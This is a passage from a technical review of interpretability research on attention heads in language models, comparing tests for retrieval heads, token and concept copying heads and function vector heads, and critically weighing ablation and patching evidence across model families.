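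*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ranking under harder conditions in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. Heads chosen by the ranking were unrestricted, while all others could see only the last 1,024 tokens. With a quarter of all heads chosen, needle scores fell from a range of 92.7 to 99.6 across the models to a range of 37.2 to 71.3. Scores were much lower, at 12.7 to 17.1, when a random quarter of the layers was left unrestricted instead. A search that selected the same number of heads by their effect on needle performance scored higher than the ranking, at 50.2 to 83.6.

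Some of that advantage is expected, because the search optimised almost what the test measured. Ghaddar and colleagues also point out that heads can behave differently once others have lost their long-range attention, which no fixed ranking can reflect. Still, the result suggests that the induction ranking identifies many but not all of the heads that retrieval needs.

### Copying tokens and copying words

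It might miss some partly because induction, as usually defined, works one token at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy in two ways. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, whether or not it means anything, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which may span several tokens.

The idea comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish sounding out a word's letters from recognising the whole word. A patient who could no longer sound out words after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

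Feucht and colleagues identify both kinds of head by activation patching. In their example, a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The intact prompt contains some random tokens, "waxwing", the same random tokens again, and then "w". The corrupted prompt has different random tokens throughout its first half, so there is nothing to copy. They save a head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the intact prompt, patch it into the same position in the corrupted prompt, and measure how much more likely "ax" becomes after "w".

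The head's output comes from the position before "w", where the next token is "w" and not "ax". If it makes "ax" more likely one step later, it has probably passed on information about the whole word. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word, and measures the effect on the very next token:

$$\mathrm{concept}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := a_h^{p}) - P(c_2 \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

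$$\mathrm{token}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big(P(r_1 \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := a_h^{p}) - P(r_1 \mid \tilde p)\Big)$$

Here *p* is the intact prompt, the tilde marks the corrupted prompt, and *a* is the output of head *h*. *C* is a set of 1,024 names and other terms, *R* is a set of random token sequences, and subscripts give each token's position within its item.

Token heads are broadly the heads that the older induction test identifies. In Llama 2 7B, the token copying score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the next token on random sequences. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word instead, and the concept copying score correlates at 0.44 with that attention. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane".

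Few heads score high on both. The two scores are negatively correlated in Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B. But some heads do a little of each. For example, layer 11, head 2 in Llama 2 7B has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words.

Single heads have tiny effects on whole words. The highest concept copying score in Llama 2 7B is 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and around ten times the next highest. As a check, Feucht and colleagues measured how much heads raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. In all four models, the largest of these effects was at most a third of the largest for real names, so the heads do seem to favour meaningful units. Because the effects are so small, though, the case for two routes depends mainly on what happens when groups of heads are removed.

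### Removing each kind of copying head

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a matching list with the last entry missing. The second list could be a translation, a list of synonyms or antonyms, the same words in capitals, or an exact copy. In one version of the copying task, the lists contained random tokens instead of words. They used mean ablation, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over 1,024 ordinary documents.

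| Model | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Copying of nonsense fails; other tasks survive | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer; copying and capitals survive |
| Llama 3 8B | Similar, though capitals seem to use both routes | Similar, though capitals seem to use both routes |
| OLMo 2 7B | Similar | Similar, but copying of nonsense also suffers |
| Pythia 6.9B | Translation, synonyms and antonyms also suffer | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer most |

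In Llama 2 7B, the two ablations have almost opposite effects. The model can still copy a list of English words after either ablation, presumably because either route is enough. The separation is weaker for single-token words, where the end of the word is also the next token.

Pythia fits the account less well, because removing its token heads harms tasks that depend on meaning. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion. That is plausible, but Pythia also differs from the other models in its data and design. Running the same ablation on an OLMo 2 checkpoint from about 0.3 trillion tokens would test this better.

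Models begin to paraphrase when some of their token heads are removed. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B two copies of a literary sentence and had it write a third. With the top 32 token heads removed, the model wrote a shorter sentence with nearly the same meaning. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved a phrase about opalescent light to the end. When asked to copy a Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote an equivalent one-line version.

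These are selected examples and don't show how often each result occurs. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether. Llama 3 8B was the only model whose rewritten code was still correct. With 32 heads removed, Pythia's version of the literary sentence was much poorer and drifted into invented statements. It copied more faithfully with 16 heads removed and more of the sentence given to start from.

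The two routes make a copy score harder to interpret, although Feucht and colleagues did not measure copy scores. Many words in a needle are single tokens, and on those a concept head could attend to the token the model is generating and get full credit. On a multi-token word such as "windowpane", it would attend to "ane" while the model generated "window", and get no credit. A list of retrieval heads from an ordinary English needle may therefore include both concept heads and token heads. Bayram's needles should favour token heads, because a passphrase of five random characters has no meaning to copy.

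### Copying heads and function vector heads

Based only on the definitions, a pure copying head should have a function vector (FV) score close to zero. It writes a different word in each prompt, and these differences mostly cancel out in the average output used to compute the score.

Feucht and colleagues nevertheless found weak positive correlations between concept copying scores and FV scores in all four models. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest FV score, by a large margin.

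They then tested whether the two groups of heads contribute the same thing by patching each group's outputs from one translation prompt into another. Patching the top concept heads changed which word Llama 2 7B expressed. When they patched these heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model produced the word from the Spanish prompt in Chinese, and the effect was strongest with about 80 heads. Patching the top FV heads changed the output language. When they patched these from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English instead of Russian.

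The FV result depends on the languages, since patching the FV heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Removing FV heads harms translation about as much as removing concept heads does, because a model needs to know both the word and the target language. Only patching, therefore, distinguished the two groups.

### Task heads and retrieval heads

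In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in question answering, using chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They scored heads by relevance, a method that starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the model, dividing the credit among the components that contributed to it. A head's relevance depends on what it writes as well as where it attends.

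They first separated heads that use the prompt from heads that use stored knowledge. In one condition, the model read a passage with a planted false answer and gave that answer. In the other, it had no passage and answered correctly from memory. They called the 100 heads with the highest relevance in the first condition relative to the second "in-context heads", and the 100 with the reverse pattern "parametric heads".

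In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 in-context heads damaged answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' method, which selects heads by where they attend. This suggests that where a head attends is only a rough guide to how much it contributes to an answer.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then divided up the work of the heads that read the prompt. For each head they added up the relevance that passed through its attention to the words of the question, and separately through its attention to the answer in the passage:

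$$\rho_{\mathrm{task}}(h) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \mathrm{question}} \rho_j(h) \qquad\qquad \rho_{\mathrm{ret}}(h) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \mathrm{answer}} \rho_j(h)$$

Here *ρⱼ(h)* is the positive relevance that passes through head *h*'s attention to token *j*. The 40 heads with the highest left-hand scores are "task heads", and the 40 with the highest right-hand scores are "retrieval heads". For example, a head with a relevance of 0.30 through the question and 0.02 through the answer would rank high as a task head, while one with 0.03 and 0.25 would rank high as a retrieval head.

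A head that scores 0.25 for both roles could be on both lists, because the rankings are separate. The main results don't count shared heads, so they don't show how much the two roles overlap. They do show that relevance through the question peaks in the middle layers, while relevance through the answer peaks later. In Llama 3.1, most heads on each list are strong in-context heads. In the other two models, many task heads are only moderately in-context, and some in Gemma 2 lean towards stored knowledge.

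To test the task heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues gave a model a short biography and a question, such as where the person was educated. They saved each task head's output at the last token, multiplied it by two or three, and inserted it while the model read a different biography with no question. The model usually answered the first question about the new person.

To test the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it, again without asking the model a question. The model usually wrote the title. The table gives recall, the share of the expected answer that appeared in the output.

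| Model | Random heads, task test | Task heads | Random heads, copying test | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.00 | 94.75 | 15.94 | 93.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.50 | 88.50 | 8.56 | 97.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.50 | 88.00 | 3.89 | 87.36 |

These effects are large in three model families, but the copying test intervened strongly on attention, adding 5 to the heads' raw attention values on the title and then multiplying them by 1,000. It shows that the heads' OV circuits can write out whatever the heads attend to, but not that their QK circuits would have found the title without the intervention. Both tests also used random heads as the comparison. Running the copying test on the task heads, and the task test on the retrieval heads, would show more directly whether the two groups have different functions.

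Kahardipraja and colleagues also found some evidence of what retrieval heads do when their attention is left unaltered. They trained a simple classifier on how strongly each retrieval head's output favoured the answer token. In all three models, it distinguished answers taken from the passage from answers taken from memory with an AUC of at least 94%, where 50% is chance. The heads' attention, weighted by the same measure, located the answer in the passage 84% to 97% of the time.

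Task heads resemble FV heads, but the two labels come from different tests. For task heads, the inserted vectors came from single heads on single prompts, while a function vector adds up average head outputs over many prompts. Those single prompts also specified the task with a question instead of a set of examples. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that the task heads selected for question answering did not work for translation, but a new selection of 15 heads did. Todd and colleagues found that largely the same heads mattered across their tasks in GPT-J. Some task heads may therefore be too specialised to rank high on an FV score averaged over many tasks.

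This study and Feucht and colleagues' both support a division between heads that convey the task and heads that fetch the content. Neither reports how many heads have both a high copy score and a high FV score. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads tend to have above-average induction scores, so if retrieval heads are largely induction heads, some relationship between retrieval heads and FV scores is likely too.

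### When retrieval heads appear in training

Tracking heads during training could show whether one kind develops from another. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo 2 7B had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The count stayed at roughly 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly, but notes that this is a single training run and that its data or learning-rate schedule might have caused the rise.

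The series doesn't support the claim that retrieval heads form late. At the first checkpoint, after 84 billion tokens, about 100 heads already passed the test, more than the 87 Bayram found in the finished model, so the series can't show when those heads first appeared. The number of heads that passed increased at 2,014 billion tokens, but Bayram ran the ablations only on finished models, so it isn't known whether the additional heads did any retrieving.

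The finished model's counts make the increase harder to interpret. They range only from 81 to 95, whereas a plateau of 300 to 449 would be 29% to 44% of the model's 1,024 heads. Bayram doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason could be the length of the test texts, which affects the count, as does the cut-off. The published settings give text lengths for the finished model but not for the checkpoints. However, changing the settings and random seeds moved the finished model's count by only a few heads.

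Alternatively, the heads may have changed again after the last checkpoint. All 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of training, and the released model also went through a shorter second stage. More than 200 heads would have had to fall back below the cut-off during that second stage.

The test itself may also be unstable, because it checks only whether a head's most attended token is in the needle. If many heads moved a little of their spare attention away from the first token of the text, a large number could pass the cut-off together without taking on a new role. At step 700,000, in the middle of the plateau, the count dropped to 112 and then recovered. It seems unlikely that some 200 heads lost a learned ability and regained it almost at once, so the drop is some evidence that the test is unstable. Measuring needle accuracy at each checkpoint and removing the additional heads would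 help to decide between these explanations.

Bayram's checkpoints give little evidence about whether retrieval heads appear before or after induction and FV heads. In Pythia, induction heads appear at about 2 billion tokens and FV heads at about 34 billion, both earlier than Bayram's first checkpoint. The jump in OLMo 2 comes after nearly seven times as many tokens as a Pythia model's entire training run. The two models also differ in data and design, and the researchers used different tests. A useful comparison would need all three scores for the same heads at the same checkpoints, starting within the first few billion tokens.

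## Rival tests for retrieval heads and how far they agree

The copy score counts a head only when it attends to the exact needle token the model is writing, so it can miss retrieval when the model paraphrases or answers in a different language from the text. Later tests drop part of this condition. Some measure attention from the question instead of the answer, and others measure a head's output as well as its attention. When researchers run two of these tests on the same model, the resulting lists of heads overlap much more than chance but still differ in many heads, including some of the highest-ranked ones.

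### Attention from the question

The query-focused score comes from *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. It measures where a head attends while the model reads the question, before the model has written any of the answer. The researcher gives the model a long text followed by a question *q*, and marks the passages *D* that are relevant to it. With *A* as the share of attention that the head gives from question token *i* to text token *j*, the score for one question is:

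$$\mathrm{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D} A_{ij}$$

A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the relevant passages, averaged over the tokens of the question. For example, if the shares for a three-token question are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the head's score is 0.3. The score is the same whether the attention falls on one word or spreads over sixty, and the model doesn't have to repeat any of them. The heads with the highest average score over a set of questions are called QRHeads. The main list of QRHeads came from 70 questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories.

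When a test measures heads may matter as much as how it scores them. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* applies the same score to models that take both images and text. Masking the top heads while the model read the prompt and wrote the answer did much more damage than masking them only while it wrote the answer. Some retrieval therefore seems to happen before the first word of the answer. The copy score starts at that word, so it would miss a head that works only at the earlier stage.

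A head could also score well by attending to whatever stands out in the text, regardless of the question. To correct for this, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* computes each score again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracts this second score from the first.

### What a head writes towards the answer

The query-focused score still measures only attention. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a test called LOCOS that also takes the OV circuit into account. In their example, the needle connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. The model can answer "Eiffel Tower" by copying, but it has to use the meaning of the needle to answer "Yuki" when asked, say, which character has been to Paris.

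Suppose two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" as the model is about to answer "Yuki". Head A gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention, but its output doesn't change the logit of "Yuki". Head B gives the phrase only 0.08 of its attention, but its output raises that logit by 1.3. A test based on attention ranks A higher, while LOCOS ranks B higher.

The contribution of text position *j* to the logit of the right token *y*, through one head, is:

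$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V x_j$$

Here *u* is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of *y*, and the rest is the head's output from position *j*. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N* tokens, this is:

$$\mathrm{LOCOS}(h) = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \mathrm{needle}} \phi_j$$

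The final score is the average over all steps where the model writes a correct answer token. In Gema and colleagues' illustrative example, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Twelve of those other tokens would add about 0.23 on average, so the difference is 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that favour "Yuki" wherever they attend, perhaps because it is a common name.

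Gema and colleagues chose heads using NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model has to match the question to the needle by meaning. The highest copy score in a model was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test and only 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the matching rule, which gives no credit to a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" while the model writes "Yuki". The copy score also divides by the length of the needle, which may contribute to the drop. If they kept that division, a one-token answer from a 12-token needle could score at most 1/12, or about 0.08.

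LOCOS is also limited, because it counts only a head's direct effect on the logit. A head scores low if later layers have to process its output before it favours the right answer. This could bias the ranking towards late layers, where little processing remains.

### Matching a word to its translation

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* keeps the copy score's focus on the most attended token but changes what counts as a match. The needle is in one language, usually English, and the model has to answer in another. If the model writes "Pferd", a head gets credit for attending to "horse". With *f* as the mapping from English needle tokens to their translations, *yₜ* as the token written at step *t*, and *N* as the number of tokens evaluated, the retrieval-transition score is:

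$$\mathrm{RT}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j A_{tj} \in f^{-1}(y_t)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Another language model supplies the mapping. In a check against human English-to-Chinese annotations, about a third of the model's proposed matches were wrong, though it found 89% of the correct ones.

### How many heads the lists share

Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, with the needle missing or scrambled in the corrupted run. A head's score is the increase in the right answer's logit, relative to the strongest wrong answer's, when that head is patched. This score includes effects that pass through later layers.

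The table shows how many heads two tests both pick when each picks the same number of heads from the same model. The last column shows how many two random lists of that length would share.

| Tests compared | Model | Heads on each list | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused and copy score | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Query-focused and copy score | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 32 | 4 |
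| LOCOS and patching | Qwen3 8B | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| LOCOS and patching | Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval-transition and copy score (English) | Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval-transition and copy score (English) | Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 26 | 3.2 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the query-focused and copy-score tests share a quarter of their top 32 heads and half of their top 64, so many heads in one test's top 32 must be just outside the other's. The tests agree better on which heads are involved in retrieval than on which matter most. The same is true in Qwen2.5 7B.

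Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* repeated the query-focused test on three separate samples of 128 questions, each producing a list of 64 heads. Any two of these lists shared 50 to 57 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, whereas the query-focused and copy-score lists share only 32.

But the two lists differ in their data as well as their formula, since one came from chat histories and the other from the needle test. The paper separates these by running the query-focused score on needle data too. It judges each list by how well the heads' attention picks out the relevant parts of a chat history:

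| Heads chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy score on needle data | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused score on needle data | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Query-focused score on chat histories | 85.6% | 83.2% |
| Random choice | 59.8% | 57.2% |

The figures are recall, the share of relevant passages that the heads rank near the top. The formula and the data contribute about equally in Llama, and the formula contributes more in Qwen. The query-focused score has an advantage in this comparison because the task ranks passages by the attention they receive from the question, which is what the score measures. The copy-score heads do surprisingly well despite this disadvantage.

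The chance column makes the overlap between LOCOS and patching look more impressive than it is, because both tests mostly pick late layers. If both lists for Qwen3 8B were drawn at random from the same six layers, which contain 192 heads, they would share two or more heads about 9% of the time. Gema and colleagues conclude that the ten heads on a LOCOS list are best read as a group that matters together, not as individually important heads.

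Some of the disagreement probably comes from LOCOS picking heads that do no retrieval. In Gemma 3 12B, its top ten includes several first-layer heads, and patching picks none of them. Gema and colleagues suggest that these could be an artefact of ignoring later layers, or that other heads might make up for them individually. The artefact seems more likely, because a first-layer head works only with the tokens themselves and their positions. When the model is about to answer, such a head has no information about what the question asked, so it can't use the question to find the needle.

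### Which heads do more damage when removed

Because the lists agree so little on the top heads, researchers have tried to decide between them by ablation. In the first comparison, masking the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B made it fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copy scores did much less damage, even though those heads had been selected using the needle test. In Qwen2.5 7B, masking 16 query-focused heads also did more damage than masking 16 copy-score heads, but the gap was narrower at 32.

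Gema and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 800 new NoLiMa questions, in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. They disabled a head by replacing its query with an average one, so the content of the question no longer affected where the head attended. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely an answer's word sequence matches the expected one.

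Qwen3 8B scored 0.401 with all its heads. Removing 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to 0.000, while removing the 50 heads with the highest copy scores left it at 0.292. Removing random heads never took it below 0.358. Of the three, removing LOCOS heads also lowered the score most in the other five models, though Qwen3 32B still scored 0.077 without 50 of them.

The comparison is uneven because Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa to choose the LOCOS heads but the ordinary needle test to choose the copy-score heads. They also computed copy scores on NoLiMa, but these are so low that the ranking may be largely noise. Removing the top five heads in that ranking raised the score to 0.428.

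Their attention-only control is a better comparison. It uses the same questions and subtraction as LOCOS but replaces the contribution *φ* with the attention share *A*. Removing the top 50 heads on this measure reduced Qwen3 8B's score to 0.148. So about half of the 0.292 gap between the copy score and LOCOS in this model comes from the difference in data and subtraction, and only the other half comes from measuring what the head writes.

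The benefit of measuring what heads write also varies between models. LOCOS clearly beat the attention-only control in Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 12B, and the two were about equal in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The result reversed in Gemma 3 27B, where removing 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced the score to 0.118, while removing 20 LOCOS heads left it at 0.369.

Gema and colleagues checked whether this reversal came from ignoring later layers. They used a tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction at each layer for what later layers usually do. The corrected LOCOS nearly matched the attention-only control when they removed many heads, but did worse than the uncorrected version when they removed only a few, so the reversal remains largely unexplained.

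One could also object that the whole comparison is circular. LOCOS picks the heads that add most to the logit of the right answer, so removing them is bound to lower that logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. In reply, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most *negative* scores, which they describe as adding strongly to the right answer from outside the needle. If the result were circular, removing these heads should also hurt performance, but performance stayed close to normal.

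This reply is only partly convincing. Gema and colleagues' own derivation shows that a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and makes the right answer less likely. Removing such heads would help the model and could hide the harm from removing others in the group. A cleaner control would use heads that make the right answer much more likely overall but draw most of that effect from outside the needle.

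Tasks that weren't used to select the heads provide stronger evidence. Without its top 50 LOCOS heads, Qwen3 8B could still recall well-known facts and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. But its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which includes questions about where an object ended up after a series of movements. So the heads matter for using long texts in general, at least in this model.

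Across six models and these two tasks, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12 combinations. On MuSiQue, removing copy-score heads did more harm in both Gemma models and in OLMo 3.1 32B. Removing LOCOS heads also reduced accuracy on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, although by less than on NoLiMa, so the LOCOS list includes heads that help with plain copying.

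A large drop in accuracy after masking doesn't always mean that the masked heads are better retrieval heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* masked 25 heads at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on school mathematics problems in four languages. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 52.0% with random heads masked, to 38.9% with the top copy-score heads masked, and to 6.7% with the top retrieval-transition heads masked. Each problem was in the same language as its answer, so the model didn't need to translate.

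Much of that collapse may be a loss of fluency. The same paper took questions that the intact Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly but got wrong under each kind of masking, and used another model to classify the errors. In German, 64% of the errors after masking retrieval-transition heads were incoherent or repetitive text, compared with 13% after masking copy-score heads. A model that can't produce coherent text will fail any test of retrieval, so the larger drop is weak evidence that retrieval-transition heads contribute more to retrieval.

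### Do retrieval heads change from token to token?

All these tests average over many examples to produce a fixed list of heads. Lin and colleagues argue that no fixed list can describe the heads doing the copying, because those heads change too much from token to token. But in all five models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the heads active at a step were in the fixed top 100.

The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the active heads and the fixed list next to its upper limit, which is the average number of active heads divided by the length of the list. With about six heads active, the overlap with a list of 20 can't exceed about 0.3.

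| Model | Active heads per step | Overlap with top 20 | Limit | Overlap with top 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

With a list of 100 heads, the overlap is at least 89% of its highest possible value in every model, and about 99% in three of them. It is high even in Llama 2 13B, where 100 heads are only 6% of the total.

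Lin and colleagues' masking experiment also doesn't settle whether the active heads vary. The needle was a long random string that the model couldn't guess, and one wrong character counted as a failure. Masking whichever heads are attending to the right answer at every step would almost certainly break the copy either way.

A fairer test would choose the heads without first checking which ones attend to the answer. Lin and colleagues come closer to this with an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They trained a small network to predict, from the model's final hidden state, which five heads would attend most to the relevant facts. Those heads then determined which parts of the text the model could see. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with five heads from a fixed list. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

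| Model | Heads predicted at each step | Fixed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.358 | 0.343 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.384 | 0.379 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 |

Changing the heads helps in four of the five models, but by less than two points in three of those, and it hurts in Llama 3.2 3B. The advantage in Llama 3.1 8B also depends on using exactly five heads. With 10 or 20, both methods scored between 0.37 and 0.40, hardly better than random heads. Knowing which heads are active at a given moment seems somewhat useful, but much less so than the masking experiment implies.

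### Longer texts, other tasks and other languages

A fixed list might still depend on the prompts that produced it. Text length has a moderate effect. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* listed the top 5% of heads at different text lengths in six models. On average, 71% of the top text-retrieval heads at 128,000 tokens were also on the list from 8,000 tokens. The overlap was 60% when the needles were images. Random lists would share about 5%.

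The baseline for the 71% overlap is how much two lists share when only the sample changes, which was 78% to 89% in the repeated query-focused tests. Those tests used different models and questions, but they suggest that a sixteenfold increase in length changes the text-retrieval list only somewhat more than a new set of questions would.

Masking only the heads that the lists share also seems to be enough to disrupt retrieval at either length. In Qwen3-VL 8B, masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on texts of over 100,000 tokens to 9.1% for text needles and zero for image needles. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced both accuracies to zero on short texts. Query-focused heads also transfer well across lengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads selected at 32,000 tokens retrieved 85.2% of the relevant passages in chat histories of about 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6%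 for heads selected at the full length.

The kind of information retrieved changes the list of top heads more than the length does. The top heads for text needles and image needles overlapped by 51% on average. When the image was a picture of written text, the overlap with the text list rose to 79%, so the lists seem to depend on both the content retrieved and whether it arrives as text or as an image.

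Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each task they compared. They gave every head a copy score on each task and measured the cosine similarity between the tasks' scores, where 1 means the scores are proportional. The scores for two question-answering tasks had similarities of 0.84 and 0.87 in the two models, although one task required a single fact and the other a chain of three.

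The result was very different on their third task, in which the model read ten documents and had to give the numbers of the two that supported a claim. Zhao and colleagues scored the heads in two ways, by copying of the document number and by attention to the supporting text. The similarity between the two was only 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral. Heads that copy the number and heads that find the evidence could both reasonably be called retrieval heads, but they are almost entirely different heads.

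Copy scores are still related to task performance. Zhao and colleagues trained models on artificial versions of each task and tested them on the real one. The more closely a model's copy scores resembled those of a model trained on real data, the better it tended to perform. To test whether the heads were responsible, they took a Llama 3 8B trained to look up entries in artificial dictionaries, which scored 0.48 on real single-fact questions. They replaced the outputs of 71 heads that had positive copy scores in both models with outputs from the model trained on real data. This raised accuracy on the questions to 0.73, while replacing 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. The model trained on artificial data was using many of the right heads, but less effectively.

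The language of the test affects which heads qualify less than the choice of test does. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* ran the ordinary copy-score test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. The share of heads that qualified in all five languages was 57.6% in Qwen2.5 7B, 45.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5-mini. Most of the others qualified in more than one language, and between 12% and 26% qualified in just one.

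These figures probably understate the agreement. The paper counts any head with a score of at least 0.01, while Wu and colleagues used 0.1, so many of the heads on its lists hardly ever copy. A tiny difference in score can put such a head on one language's list but not another's. The rankings of the 50 strongest heads in Qwen2.5 7B mostly correlate at between 0.61 and 0.95 across languages. The paper doesn't report how much a single language's list would change with new needles, so it's unclear how much of the variation is due to language.

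### What to ask of a list of retrieval heads

Anyone using a list of retrieval heads most needs to know which test selected them. The test may have selected heads that attend to the word the model is writing, to a relevant passage while the model reads the question, or to a word in another language. It may instead have selected heads that raise the logit of the right answer. Researchers need to know which heads attend to distant passages if they want to save memory by discarding the text that most heads have stored. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer also requires knowing what those heads output.

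The number of heads that count as retrieval heads also depends on the cut-off score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the multilingual study's cut-off of 0.01 gave 183 heads across five languages, compared with 40 at the usual 0.1. A rule such as "the top 5%" avoids this problem, but it selects the same proportion of heads in every model, so it can't be used to tell whether one model has a higher proportion of retrieval heads than another.

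A difference between two lists is hard to interpret without a repeat of the same test on new examples, because many lists come from very little material. The multilingual study used three needles per language. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* used 20 questions with their evidence per condition and placed each piece of evidence at six depths.

If ablation is the evidence for a list of retrieval heads, the heads should be selected on different data from the test data, and the random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers. The ablated model should also still be able to write coherently. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* found that masking the top 10% of heads often made a model repeat itself until it reached its length limit, so the main experiments masked 5%. The paper also tried a narrower intervention that blocked only the flow of information from the evidence to the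 question and the answer through the chosen heads. Retrieval still fell substantially, which is better evidence that these heads retrieve than any result from masking them entirely.

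## Whether function vector heads behave alike across model families

Researchers have reported function vector (FV) heads in many model families, but such a report can mean that some heads get a high FV score, that their summed output makes the model do the task, or that the vector for a task stays the same across different forms of prompt. A model could meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Almost every model has heads with a measurable score, though the size of the scores varies a lot. The vector works well in some models and poorly in others, and it changes considerably with the form of the prompt.

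### How large the scores are

Yin and Steinhardt found that FV scores varied much more across their 12 models than induction scores, which differed little. The differences in FV scores had no clear relation to model size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B had markedly higher top FV scores than the other models, while Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B had very low scores.

They suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small to develop FV heads, and that something in Llama 2's design may lower its scores. They point to head dimension to explain the high scores. Head dimension is the length of the vector that a head computes before its output matrix maps that vector into the residual stream. This dimension is 256 in Pythia 1B and 128 in Pythia 1.4B, but only 64 to 80 in their other models of similar size. A head with more dimensions might carry more information about a task.

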